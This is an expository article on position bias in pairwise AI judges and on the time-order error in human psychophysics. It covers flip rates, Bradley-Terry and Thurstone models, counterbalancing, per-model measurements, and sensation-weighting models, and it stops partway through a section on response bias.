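# Order effects in pairwise AI judges and the psychophysics of correcting them

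## How a pairwise judgment is made and scored

A pairwise judge is a person or model that compares two items and picks the one that is better, heavier, or louder. Psychologists have studied such judgments since the nineteenth century. Developers of language models now rely on them too, often using another language model as the judge. That model reads a question and two responses and picks the better response. An order effect is any change in the verdict caused by which item comes first.

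A developer asks a judge model to compare two summaries of the same news article, X and Y. With X in the first slot and Y in the second, the judge picks X. The developer then swaps them, changing nothing else, and the judge picks Y. It has chosen the first slot both times, so its preferred summary changed with the order.

Reversals like this are common. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four judge models then compared the summaries two at a time, in both orders, with no option to call a draw. That gave 1,200 pairs per judge. Depending on the judge and on the layout of the prompt, the judge picked the same slot in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs. This share is the flip rate. It needs no answer key: a swap cannot change which summary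 is better, so a verdict that turns on the order is wrong in at least one of the orders. (If the summaries are equally good it is wrong in both, though a judge that has to name a winner then had no right answer to give.)

A flip does not show which of the two verdicts to discard. A judge can also have a low flip rate and still be bad. For example, a judge that always picked the longer summary would never flip. This is a realistic concern, because the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons before Zarei and colleagues held the summaries to a fixed length budget.

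### Where the verdicts go

Some verdicts are used in benchmarks. The organisers put the same questions to many models, have the judge compare the responses in pairs, and combine the verdicts into a win rate or score for each model. Errors in the verdicts can put a model in the wrong place in the ranking.

Developers use other verdicts for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce responses with higher rewards. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers commonly train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. They fit it to comparisons so that the winning response gets a higher number than the losing one. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the comparisons, and reinforcement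 learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does.

RLAIF is attractive because it saves most of the cost of human labels. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list position bias (the AI literature's name for the order effect) among its faults. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the winning and losing responses. With or without a reward model, the training step needs only the winner and loser of each pair. Unless the order of the responses is also stored, there is no way to tell later whether a response won because of its quality or its position.

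### Two-alternative forced choice

The laboratory task closest to pairwise judging is two-alternative forced choice. On each trial, a participant is given two stimuli, usually one after the other, and must say which is greater, without the option of answering "equal". One stimulus, the standard, has the same magnitude on every trial, while the other, the comparison, varies. For example, the standard might be a 500-millisecond tone and the comparison a tone lasting between 400 and 600 milliseconds. The experimenter counts how often the participant judges the comparison to be longer.

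That proportion climbs in an S-shape from near 0 to near 1 as the comparison gets longer. The curve is the psychometric function, and a common formula for it is the logistic:

$$\Psi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-a)/b}}$$

Here *x* is the magnitude of the comparison. The parameter *b* sets how gradually the curve rises, so a participant with fine discrimination has a small *b*. The parameter *a* is the point of subjective equality, the magnitude at which the participant picks the comparison half the time. With *a* = 480, the participant judges a 480-millisecond tone equal to the 500-millisecond standard.

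A point of subjective equality can differ from physical equality without any order effect. For example, a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length, whichever comes first. To find an order effect, the experimenter has to plot separate curves for the trials with the standard first and the trials with the comparison first, and see whether they differ. Experimenters run both orders so that any effect of order will balance out, but the psychologist Bausenhart observes that they often then disregard the effect by merging the data.

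The quality of a language model's response is harder to put on a scale than the duration of a tone. Duration can be measured in milliseconds before anyone listens, but a response has no measured quality to plot on the horizontal axis, so the scale has to be estimated from the judge's choices.

### From choices to scores

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out a way to get one, and he meant it for handwriting specimens and children's drawings as much as for weights. He began from the fact that people contradict themselves. The same person gives different verdicts on the same two specimens on different occasions, so the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. In Thurstone's model each item produces a momentary internal value, normally distributed around a mean *S* with standard deviation σ. (He did not claim to have found a bell curve in anybody's head. He defined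 the scale as the spacing that makes the distributions normal.) At each comparison the judge has one such value for each item and picks the item with the larger. This is the difference model: the verdict depends only on the noisy difference between two internal values. Since the difference between two jointly normal values is itself normal,

$$S_1 - S_2 = z_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

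where $z_{12}$ is the standard normal deviate for the proportion of comparisons that item 1 wins (0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70%) and *r* is the correlation between the fluctuations of the two items. Thurstone thought *r* could have either sign. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes it positive; an unusually fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse, which makes it negative.

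Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* includes an example of the formula. Specimen B's mean is above specimen A's by one standard deviation of A's impressions, and B's impressions have a standard deviation 1.5 times as large as A's. If *r* is zero, the difference between the two impressions has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1.5²), or 1.80. Dividing 1 by 1.80 gives a *z* of 0.55, so B wins 71% of the time. If B's impressions varied only as much as A's, B would win 76% of the time with the same difference in means.

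Thurstone's Case V, the simplest version of the law, assumes that all items have the same spread and that *r* is zero. With that common spread as the unit, the formula becomes $S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,z_{12}$. Thurstone allowed no "equal" answers and assumed that the sign of the difference decides the verdict, however small the difference. He conceded that this was "probably not absolutely correct" for very small differences but ignored the problem.

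The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, has the same structure with logistic noise in place of normal noise. Item *i* has a score $\theta_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta_j - \theta_i}}$$

so that the log-odds of the choice equal the difference between the two scores. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the two models as the logistic and the probit case of one statistical family. Little hangs on the choice between them. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), Bradley-Terry gives nearly the same estimates as Case V and is easier to compute. Because only differences matter, adding 5 to every score would change no prediction, and the analyst has to pin the scale down somewhere. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does it by making the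 scores sum to zero.

Suppose a judge picks response X over response Y in 70% of comparisons, and Y over a third response, Z, in 60%. The odds for X against Y are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, so X scores 0.85 above Y. By the same calculation, Y scores 0.41 above Z.

| Pair | Share won | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstone Case V gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 70% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
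| Y over Z | 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| X over Z (predicted) | 78% | 1.25 | 1.10 |

The gaps add, up to rounding, so X should score 1.25 above Z and beat it 78% of the time, a prediction that requires no direct comparison of the two. Case V gives the same 78% in different units. If the scores are set to sum to zero, X gets 0.70, Y gets −0.15 and Z gets −0.55. If X then wins only 60% of direct comparisons with Z, no three scores will reproduce all three proportions. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the whole set of choices most probable.

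### The balance condition

Neither formula has a term for the slot. Both models therefore assume that swapping the items leaves the probability of choosing each of them where it was. Write P(X | XY) for the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, and P(X | YX) for the probability that it picks X when X comes second. The balance condition is

$$P(X \mid XY) = P(X \mid YX)$$

In a forced-choice experiment, order invariance means that the psychometric functions for the two orders coincide. People's judgments depend on order even with very simple stimuli. Gustav Fechner noted this in 1860, and psychologists call it the time-order error.

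For a deterministic judge, the condition means that each verdict must reverse when the two answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this rule on a sample of 1,120 answer pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite broke it on 25% of judgments, Qwen-3-4B on 44% and Llama3-8B on 76%.

A flip is weaker evidence of an order effect when the judge is noisy. A judge that picks X 70% of the time in either order, with each verdict independent of the last, satisfies the balance condition exactly but still picks the same slot twice on 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Balance requires those flips to divide evenly, with 21% of pairs going to the first slot both times and 21% to the second. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the judge is and which slot is picked in more of the flips. Zarei and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero,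 the setting at which a model always takes its most likely next token. This removes most of the randomness, but their two reasoning judges could still give different verdicts on identical prompts.

A judge that never varies also raises a question about the models, because a proportion such as 70% must then come from many questions instead of repeated judgments of one pair. Thurstone made a similar substitution when he had a group of people each judge a pair once, instead of having one person judge it many times. He thought this was probably safe for lifted weights but "not so certain" for handwriting.

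### Removing a bias and hiding it

A judge that picks X over Y on 90% of trials when X is first and on 50% when X is second badly breaks the balance condition. But if a developer shows the two orders equally often and pools the verdicts (counterbalancing), X wins 70% of the trials and gets a lead of 0.85, just as it did with the judge in the worked example.

Whether 0.85 is the right lead depends on how often this judge would pick X if the slot had no influence, and the two percentages fit more than one answer. The first slot might triple the odds of whatever stands in it. Odds of 3 to 1 for X would then become 9 to 1 with X first and 1 to 1 with X second, which are the observed 90% and 50%. Without the slot's influence, the judge would pick X 75% of the time, a lead of 1.10. Alternatively, the judge might pick the first slot regardless of content on 40% of trials and, on the rest, pick X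 five times in six in either order. That also yields exactly 90% and 50%, but without the slot's influence the judge would pick X 83% of the time, a lead of 1.61.

A correction removes an order effect if the resulting quality estimates match those of an order-free judge, meaning one that is equally sensitive to quality but unaffected by the slot. It hides the effect if order disappears from the summary while the estimates stay distorted. Counterbalancing hid the effect here, because it left X's lead too small on either account of the slot's influence. This error doesn't affect a developer who only wants to know which response is better, since every version puts X ahead, but it matters a good deal to anyone who uses the size of the lead. Correcting it would take the separate verdicts for each order, which can't be recovered from the pooled 70%, and some reason to believe one account over the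 other.

A common alternative to pooling, recommended by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is to run each pair in both orders, accept the verdict if it is consistent, and record a tie if it is not. If a judge has a complete position lock, meaning it always picks the first slot whatever the responses contain, this rule turns every pair into a tie and ranks the best response level with the worst. The results then show no trace of the order effect, and could equally have come from a judge that read every response carefully and found them all equally good.

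## How large order effects in AI judges are, and which way they run

If a judge must name a winner and sees each pair in both orders, either the same response wins both times, the first slot wins both times (a share *F* of pairs), or the second slot does (a share *S*). The flip rate is *F* + *S*, and *F* − *S* gives the direction of the effect.

Some evaluations report only how often the judge picked the first slot, over all its verdicts. That figure carries much less information. A response that wins in both orders wins once from each slot, so the consistent pairs always split their verdicts evenly, and only the difference between *F* and *S* can move the total:

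$$\text{first-slot share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{F - S}{2}$$

If *F* and *S* are both large, they cancel out. The table gives four results from Zarei and colleagues' experiment on summaries of *Guardian* articles, with 1,200 pairs in each row. The judge read the article either before or after the two summaries.

| Judge | Article | Same winner | First slot twice (*F*) | Second slot twice (*S*) | Flip rate | First-slot share |
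|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | after | 76.3% | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 72.9% | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 51.4% | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 46.8% | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% | 75.6% |

GPT-OSS-120b changed its preferred summary on almost a quarter of the pairs when the order was swapped, even though it chose the first slot in 49.5% of its verdicts, which looks unbiased.

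A lopsided first-slot share does guarantee flips, because *F* + *S* can never be smaller than the gap between *F* and *S*. In *MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model compared video edits by professional editors with edits by an AI model. It chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second. The difference of 35.4 points is *F* − *S*, so the judge must have flipped on at least 35% of pairs. The flip rate could be as high as 76%, and only the paired verdicts could narrow the range.

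### Flips and noise

Random variation flips verdicts toward the first slot as often as toward the second, so it cannot cause a swing like the one in MEDit-Bench. The judge there also gave the same verdict on 83% to 87% of pairs when Ogata and colleagues repeated a run in the same order.

The flip rate from noise alone also has a ceiling of 50%, because a judge that picks response X with probability *p* in either order flips at a rate of 2*p*(1 − *p*). *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from four families of open models flipped on 55.4% of pairs overall: Gemma on 78.8%, Yi on 53.4%, Llama on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%. Gemma's rate is far higher than this kind of noise can produce. If Gemma ignored the content and picked the first slot with probability *q* each time, its flip rate would be *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and 78.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 88%. A *q* of 12% fits equally well,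 but the paper concludes that the first slot is the favored one because the four judges together gave it 77.8% of their verdicts. The flip rates for Llama and Qwen could come from a mild order effect or from noise alone.

Papers name these quantities differently, and the same name can cover different things. The 13.6% "flip rate" in Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) is the share of repeated trials that went against the majority verdict for that question, and doesn't involve swapping. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) separates three measures. Roughly, position consistency is how often the verdict survives a swap, preference fairness is which way it leans, and repetition stability is how often identical runs agree. Where a judge may answer "equal", some papers also count a change from a preference to a tie as an error, which raises the error rate.

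### The first measurements

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported order effects in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which did much to popularise language models as judges. They sampled two similar answers from GPT-3.5 to each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a question set for chat assistants, and had three judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the answer shown first.

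In the same year, Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* how much the order of answers could change a result. With ChatGPT as the judge, the small open model Vicuna-13B could beat ChatGPT itself on 66 of 80 questions when its answers were in the favourable slot. When GPT-4 judged the same match, its verdicts conflicted across the two orders on 46% of questions, compared with only 5% when Vicuna faced Alpaca-13B, a much weaker opponent.

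### Current figures

Those judges are long obsolete, but newer ones still show the order effect. Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of 9,600 pairs across all their judges and both prompt layouts, and the verdict flipped in 3,412 of them (36%). Flips this frequent make it hard to build a ranking. Each article had four summaries, which make four possible trios, and a judge can rank a trio only if its verdict on each of the three pairs is the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V3.1, with the article placed first, met this condition for 117 of 800 trios. Verdicts that survived the swap rarely contradicted each other. Across all judges and layouts, at most 1.7% of the trios with three consistent verdicts contained a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

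*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that flips also limit accuracy, because only one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair can be right. A judge with a flip rate of 24% can therefore be right at most 88% of the time, averaged over the two orders. The limit falls to 73% at a flip rate of 53%, and to 61% at Gemma's 78.8%, which is not much better than chance.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models as judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3. For each of 258 conversations, it inserted the same advertisement at four different points in the same answer, giving 1,548 pairs that differ only in where the advertisement appears. The judges saw each pair both with and without a label marking the advertisement as sponsored, and answered six questions about it, with ties allowed. On average, they changed 31% of their verdicts when the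 order of the two versions was reversed, counting changes to or from a tie. Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.4 changed the fewest, both at about 24%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro changed the most, at 44%.

A single judge's failure rate can vary widely with the question. With the advertisement marked, GPT-5.4 failed the swap on 13% of pairs when asked which version read more naturally, and on 52% of the same pairs when asked which advertisement a reader would be more likely to click. Most of the other judges were also less steady on clicks than on naturalness, presumably because questions about hypothetical clicks give a judge less to go on than questions about prose.

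GPT-5.4 ranks near the top of one comparison but last on the LLM Position Bias Benchmark, which @LechMazur (2026) announced in April. In this benchmark, each judge compares two lightly edited versions of one story. The median model flipped on 45% of the decisive pairs, and GPT-5.4 flipped on 66%. A flip rate depends on the pairs and the question as well as the judge, so a rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

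*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports a much smaller figure for GPT-5.5. The model compared responses with citations to responses without them, and on one set of pairs the rate at which it picked the response with citations differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two orders. Like the MEDit-Bench figure, this is a swing, so it is only a lower bound on the flip rate. Other judges in the paper were given two identical plain texts, with a tie allowed, and called a tie every time. Those judges showed an order effect only when the two responses visibly differed. None of these studies covers models released since September 2026, so the size of the effect in the strongest current judges is unknown.

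### Measuring the push itself

A flip rate mixes two things, the strength of the judge's preference for a slot and the closeness of the pairs. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, try to estimate the first of these separately. In their model each pair has a preference θ, positive if response A is better, and each judge has a position bias β, positive if it favours the first slot. The log-odds that the judge picks A over B are

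$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \quad \text{(A first)}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \quad \text{(B first)}$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of β and leaves θ unchanged, so β = (ℓ<sub>AB</sub> − ℓ<sub>BA</sub>)/4. Using only one order can't separate β from θ, because a strong response in a neutral slot can produce the same odds as a mediocre one in a favoured slot. A judge returns verdicts rather than probabilities, so in practice β is estimated from many swapped pairs. On artificial data, the estimate was 0.01 for a judge built without a bias and 1.40 for one built to favour the first slot.

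Zhang and colleagues then ran three real judges at temperature zero on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. All three favoured the summary in the second slot, but by very different amounts.

| Judge | β | Chance of picking the first slot on an even pair | Pairs with first slot twice | Pairs with second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 45% | 38 | 68 |
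| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 24% | 27 | 273 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | −2.35 | 1% | 1 | 794 |

The third column is calculated from the formula with θ set to zero and ties excluded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is close to neutral, and the range of plausible values for its β includes zero, but it still picked the same slot twice on 106 pairs. At the other extreme, a response shown first to Claude-Haiku-4.5 would need odds of about 110 to 1 in its favour without the order effect to have an even chance of winning with it.

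Zhang and colleagues suggest that combining judges with different biases lets their order effects cancel. That could happen with judges that lean in opposite directions, but these three all lean the same way, so pooling them would dilute Claude-Haiku-4.5's bias without cancelling it.

### Which slot the judge favours

The early judges mostly favoured the first slot, but the evidence suggests that a model's preference is not fixed, so a developer cannot simply look it up and subtract it. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, leaned towards the first slot in the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues and towards the second in the study by Wang and colleagues that same year.

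GPT-4o-mini also seems to favour the second slot. On SummEval, it picked the second slot in both orders ten times as often as it picked the first in both, and on the *Guardian* summaries it leaned towards the second slot in both prompt layouts. Yagubyan reports the opposite. That experiment gave GPT-4o-mini 29 pairs of good answers, on tasks from coding to ethics, 50 times each. The first-shown response won the majority on 21 of the 29 pairs (72%, *p* = 0.024). With a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17 of the 29, which chance could easily produce.

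The GPT-4o-mini result is weaker evidence of an order effect than it looks, because "A" in the results may not mean the response shown first. Yagubyan randomised the order on every trial, yet on 8 of the 29 questions GPT-4o-mini returned the same verdict all 50 times. If "A" means whichever response came first, as the paper defines it, then on those questions the judge chose the same position all 50 times, regardless of which response was there. If "A" means a particular response, the unanimous verdicts are easy to explain, but the 72% measures a preference for one set of answers, not for a position. The second reading fits the numbers better.

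The evidence from DeepSeek-V3.1 is stronger, because Zarei and colleagues gave it the same 1,200 pairs in both layouts. When the article came before the summaries, the model picked the first slot twice on 52% of pairs and the second slot twice on 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. Moving the article was enough to reverse the preference (a later section covers the effects of prompt layout).

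Of the eight judges that Ai and colleagues tested, six favoured the second slot when asked for an overall preference, whether or not the advertisement was marked. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the strongest lean, choosing the first slot in only 35% to 37% of non-tied verdicts. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first slot. GPT-5.4 showed no clear lean, but its verdicts were still inconsistent when the order was swapped on 13% of pairs with the advertisement marked and 23% without. The tasks and prompts differ too much between studies to support a general shift from favouring the first slot in 2023 to favouring the second in 2026, and the open models in *Who Judges Matters* strongly favoured the first slot.

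### Do close pairs flip more?

Shi and colleagues found that the order effect grows as the gap in quality between the two responses shrinks. They tested 15 judges on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark, using responses from about 40 models. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in 2023, when its verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 46% of questions in a close match and 5% in a lopsided one.

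A judge could show this pattern without treating close pairs any differently. Suppose a judge has GPT-4o-mini's estimated bias, which adds a constant 1.14 to the log-odds of whichever response is in the second slot, and its two verdicts on a pair are independent. On an evenly matched pair, it flips 63% of the time. If the odds without the slot bias are 9 to 1 in favour of one response, the flip rate falls to 27%, and at 99 to 1 it falls to 3%. The bias is the same size throughout, but it changes fewer verdicts when one response is clearly better. To show that a judge relies on the slot more when it is undecided, an experimenter would have to find that the flip rate falls faster than this as the odds become more uneven.

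If the experimenter estimates the quality gap from the judge's own win rates, part of the relationship between the gap and the flip rate is an artifact of the calculation. A judge that flips on most pairs in a match gives each side about half the wins, so the match will look close whatever the true quality of the responses.

Zarei and colleagues measured how similar the two summaries in each pair were, which doesn't depend on the judges' verdicts. They turned each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for texts with the same embedding. If judges flip on pairs they can hardly tell apart, the flipped pairs should be more alike. They were only slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.876, compared with 0.868 for the consistent pairs. With thousands of pairs the difference is statistically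 detectable, but it is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and in three of the eight combinations of judge and layout it was not in the expected direction. A second measure, which compares who does what to whom in each summary regardless of wording, separated the two groups even less.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Text similarity is only a rough measure of how close two summaries are in quality, since they can share nearly every word and differ in the one number that matters. The summaries were also all much alike, with the same length and the same source article, which left little variation in similarity to correlate with the flips. Zarei and colleagues conclude that nearly all their pairs were hard to separate, and that the judges fell back on position throughout.

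That is plausible, but one of their own results fits poorly with it. When they allowed the answer "equal", the pairs that judges called equal in both orders had an average similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs on which the judges named a winner both times. Similarity is therefore somewhat related to whether a judge sees a difference. If flips came mainly from pairs in which the judge saw no difference, the flipped pairs should have resembled the equal pairs more closely than they did.

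Whether a judge's verdict will change when the responses are swapped is at least partly predictable from its internal activations on the original order. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Given activations from one order only, the probes predicted flips on new pairs better than a baseline without access to the activations, and this held for all four judges. The result doesn't show whether the probes detect a small perceived difference in quality, a strong pull towards one slot, or some mixture of the two.

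## The time-order error in human comparisons

Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics, lifted pairs of weights, one after the other, and judged which was heavier. He made fewer mistakes when the lighter weight came first, probably because the second weight felt slightly heavier than it was. This would have made the difference between the weights seem larger when the heavier one came second and smaller when it came first.

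Fechner called this a negative time-order error, meaning that a person underestimates the first item relative to the second. In a positive error, the person overestimates the first item relative to the second. When asked which item is greater, people therefore lean towards the second if the error is negative and towards the first if it is positive.

Researchers later reported the error for loudness, brightness, line length, taste and duration. The reports on duration often contradicted one another, sometimes within a single laboratory, as Jamieson and Petrusic (1975) recount in *Presentation order effects in duration discrimination*. Much of the confusion came from treating the error as constant when it varies.

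### Interval and level

In one of Jamieson and Petrusic's experiments, 18 students watched a small light come on twice. On some trials, one light lasted 5 seconds and the other 5.4. With half a second between the lights, the students were right 86% of the time when the longer light came second but only 40% when it came first, which is worse than guessing. Their first-slot share, the measure used for AI judges, was 27%. With eight seconds between the lights, accuracy was 79% when the longer light came second and 59% when it came first, and the first-slot share rose to 40%.

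An old explanation of the error is that the memory of the first item fades while the person waits for the second. If so, a longer wait should have made the error larger, but here it made the error smaller.

The level of the stimuli can reverse the direction of the error. Åke Hellström showed this with tones in *Factors producing and factors not producing time errors* (1978). Each of his 60 listeners heard pairs of one-second tones, separated by a second and a half, and said which was louder or that they were equal. Every session mixed two standard tones, 20 decibels apart. The comparison tones ran from 4 decibels below each standard to 4 above it, so a listener unaffected by order should have answered "first louder" and "second louder" about equally often. The table shows the answers of the two groups that heard the standard first. Each row covers 1,200 answers, including a few "uncertain"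 ones.

| Standard | Other standard in the session | First louder | Equal | Second louder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 50 dB | 630 | 407 | 135 |
| 50 dB | 30 dB | 308 | 271 | 611 |
| 50 dB | 70 dB | 549 | 471 | 164 |
| 70 dB | 50 dB | 410 | 243 | 530 |

The two middle rows come from the same set of tones. Listeners who also heard softer pairs leaned towards the second tone, and listeners who also heard louder pairs leaned towards the first. The direction depended on whether a pair was loud or soft relative to the others in that session. A constant preference for one slot cannot explain this, because each group leaned one way on its soft pairs and the other way on its loud ones. Even with standards as close as 66 and 70 decibels, all six listeners in a pilot leaned more towards the first tone on the softer pairs.

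### Type A and Type B effects

Order can move a psychometric function sideways, shifting the point of subjective equality. This shift is called the time-order error, or Type A effect. Order can also make the curve steeper or flatter, which is called the Type B effect and means that the participant has become more or less sensitive to a difference.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the difference limen, which is half the distance between the comparison values that the participant calls longer 25% and 75% of the time. A smaller limen means that the participant can detect smaller differences. The table gives invented data for two participants, calculated from the logistic formula in the first section. Each participant compares a 500-millisecond standard with comparison tones of various lengths, and the table shows the percentage of trials on which they call the comparison longer.

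| Comparison | Type A only, standard first | Type A only, comparison first | Type B only, standard first | Type B only, comparison first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | 12% | 5% | 3% | 12% |
| 450 ms | 32% | 15% | 16% | 27% |
| 500 ms | 62% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 550 ms | 85% | 68% | 84% | 73% |
| 600 ms | 95% | 88% | 97% | 88% |
| Point of subjective equality | 480 ms | 520 ms | 500 ms | 500 ms |
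| Difference limen | 44 ms | 44 ms | 33 ms | 55 ms |

The participant with only a Type A effect favours the second slot at every comparison length. The participant with only a Type B effect has no preference between two equal tones, but violates the balance condition at every other comparison length. Averaged over the two orders, this participant picks the second slot on 55.5% of trials with a 550-millisecond comparison and 44.5% with a 450-millisecond comparison. These opposite biases cancel over the whole set, so the participant picks the first slot on exactly half of all trials.

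By convention, a Type B effect is negative when the limen is smaller with the standard first. Lillie Martin and Georg Müller described a negative effect in 1899, when their participants judged lifted weights more accurately if the varying weight came second. Psychophysicists took about a century to see why this mattered for theory, according to *Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024).

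It matters because Thurstone's difference model can accommodate a Type A effect but not a Type B effect. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the internal values of the first and second items, and let the participant call the first greater when

$$X_1 - X_2 > \gamma$$

An unbiased participant has a criterion γ of zero. Any other value moves the curves for the two orders apart by 2γ without changing their steepness. In this formula, a given change in an item counts equally in either slot.

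### The sensation-weighting model

Hellström's explanation of the loudness results was that people do not compare the two items directly. They blend each one with a reference level, a sense of what is normal built up from the other stimuli and the background, and then compare the blends. In the notation of Kelber, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Internal reference updating in visual duration discrimination*, the perceived difference is

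$$D = [s_1X_1 + (1-s_1)R_1] - [s_2X_2 + (1-s_2)R_2]$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reference levels and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the weights of the two items. A weight of 1 means that the item enters the comparison unchanged. A weight below 1 pulls it towards the reference level, and a weight above 1 exaggerates its distance from that level. Hellström thinks the blending is useful on the whole. When memory has lost part of an item, an average value is a better substitute than noise.

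Suppose the first tone has a weight of 0.6, the second a weight of 0.8, and both reference levels are 450 milliseconds. Two tones of 500 milliseconds then become

- first tone: 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 450 = 480
- second tone: 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 450 = 490

and the second seems 10 milliseconds longer. With two tones of 400 milliseconds the blends are 420 and 410, and now the first seems longer. Both tones have moved towards 450, but the first has moved further. If the two reference levels are equal, the error for a pair of equal items is

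$$\text{time-order error} = (s_1 - s_2)(X - R)$$

If the second item has the greater weight, the error is negative above the reference level and positive below it. This fits the loudness data. Hellström fitted an early version of the model and estimated the reference level at about 64 decibels in the sessions with 50- and 70-decibel standards, and about 43 decibels in those with 30- and 50-decibel standards. The 50-decibel tones were therefore below the reference level in the first set of sessions and above it in the second. The first tone's weight was between 79% and 93% of the second's.

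The same two weights produce a Type B effect. Lengthening the comparison by 40 milliseconds changes *D* by 32 if the comparison comes second, but by only 24 if it comes first. With the same noise in both orders, the difference limen is a third larger when the comparison comes first. The weights also shift the curves, so for a 500-millisecond standard, the point of subjective equality is 487.5 milliseconds with the standard first and about 517 with the comparison first. In this model, the Type A and Type B effects have largely the same cause. Some versions of the model also add a constant for response bias, which can shift the curves further but cannot change their slopes.

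The model allows either weight to be larger, and Hellström has reported both cases. For loudness, the first tone had more weight when the tones were brief and close together, and the second had more when the gap was longer than about a second. He suggests that at short gaps the first item is still being processed and interferes with the second, while at long gaps memory of the first fades.

### The internal reference model

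Dyjas, Bausenhart and Ulrich proposed a stricter alternative, in which only the first item blends with the past. The participant carries a reference from trial to trial. On trial *n*, the first item updates it:

$$I_n = g\,I_{n-1} + (1-g)\,X_{1,n}$$

The participant then compares the result with the second item, which enters at full strength:

$$D_n = I_n - X_{2,n}$$

The weight *g*, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much earlier tones influence the reference. If *g* is 0.4 and a run of long tones has left the reference at 520 milliseconds, a first tone of 500 brings it to 0.4 × 520 + 0.6 × 500, or 508. A second tone of 500 then seems slightly short. The next trial starts from 508, so the influence of the earlier tones fades gradually.

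The model predicts a negative Type B effect whenever *g* is above zero, and no value of *g* can produce a positive one. With *g* at 0.4, a change to the second item counts in full and a change to the first counts for 60%, which makes the difference limen two thirds larger when the comparison comes first.

Its predictions for the Type A effect are weaker. In an experiment with one standard and comparisons spread evenly around it, the reference is sometimes above the standard and sometimes below, so the errors average out. A steady shift has to come from a nonzero criterion γ.

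| Model | Type A effect with a single standard | Type B effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difference model | only from a biased criterion | none |
| Internal reference model | only from a biased criterion, on average | negative, or none if *g* = 0 |
| Sensation-weighting model | from unequal weights and a reference level away from the standard, or from response bias | negative, none or positive |

Mathematically, the internal reference model resembles the sensation-weighting model with $s_2$ fixed at 1. Kelber and colleagues complain that without that restriction "anything goes". But Hellström's theory is narrower than his formula, since it makes a testable prediction about when the first item should have the greater weight.

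### Perception or response bias

In both models, at least part of the order effect arises in the comparison itself. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists instead attributed it to response bias, supposing that participants perceived the items correctly but favoured one button or one word, such as "louder", or required stronger evidence before choosing one of the slots.

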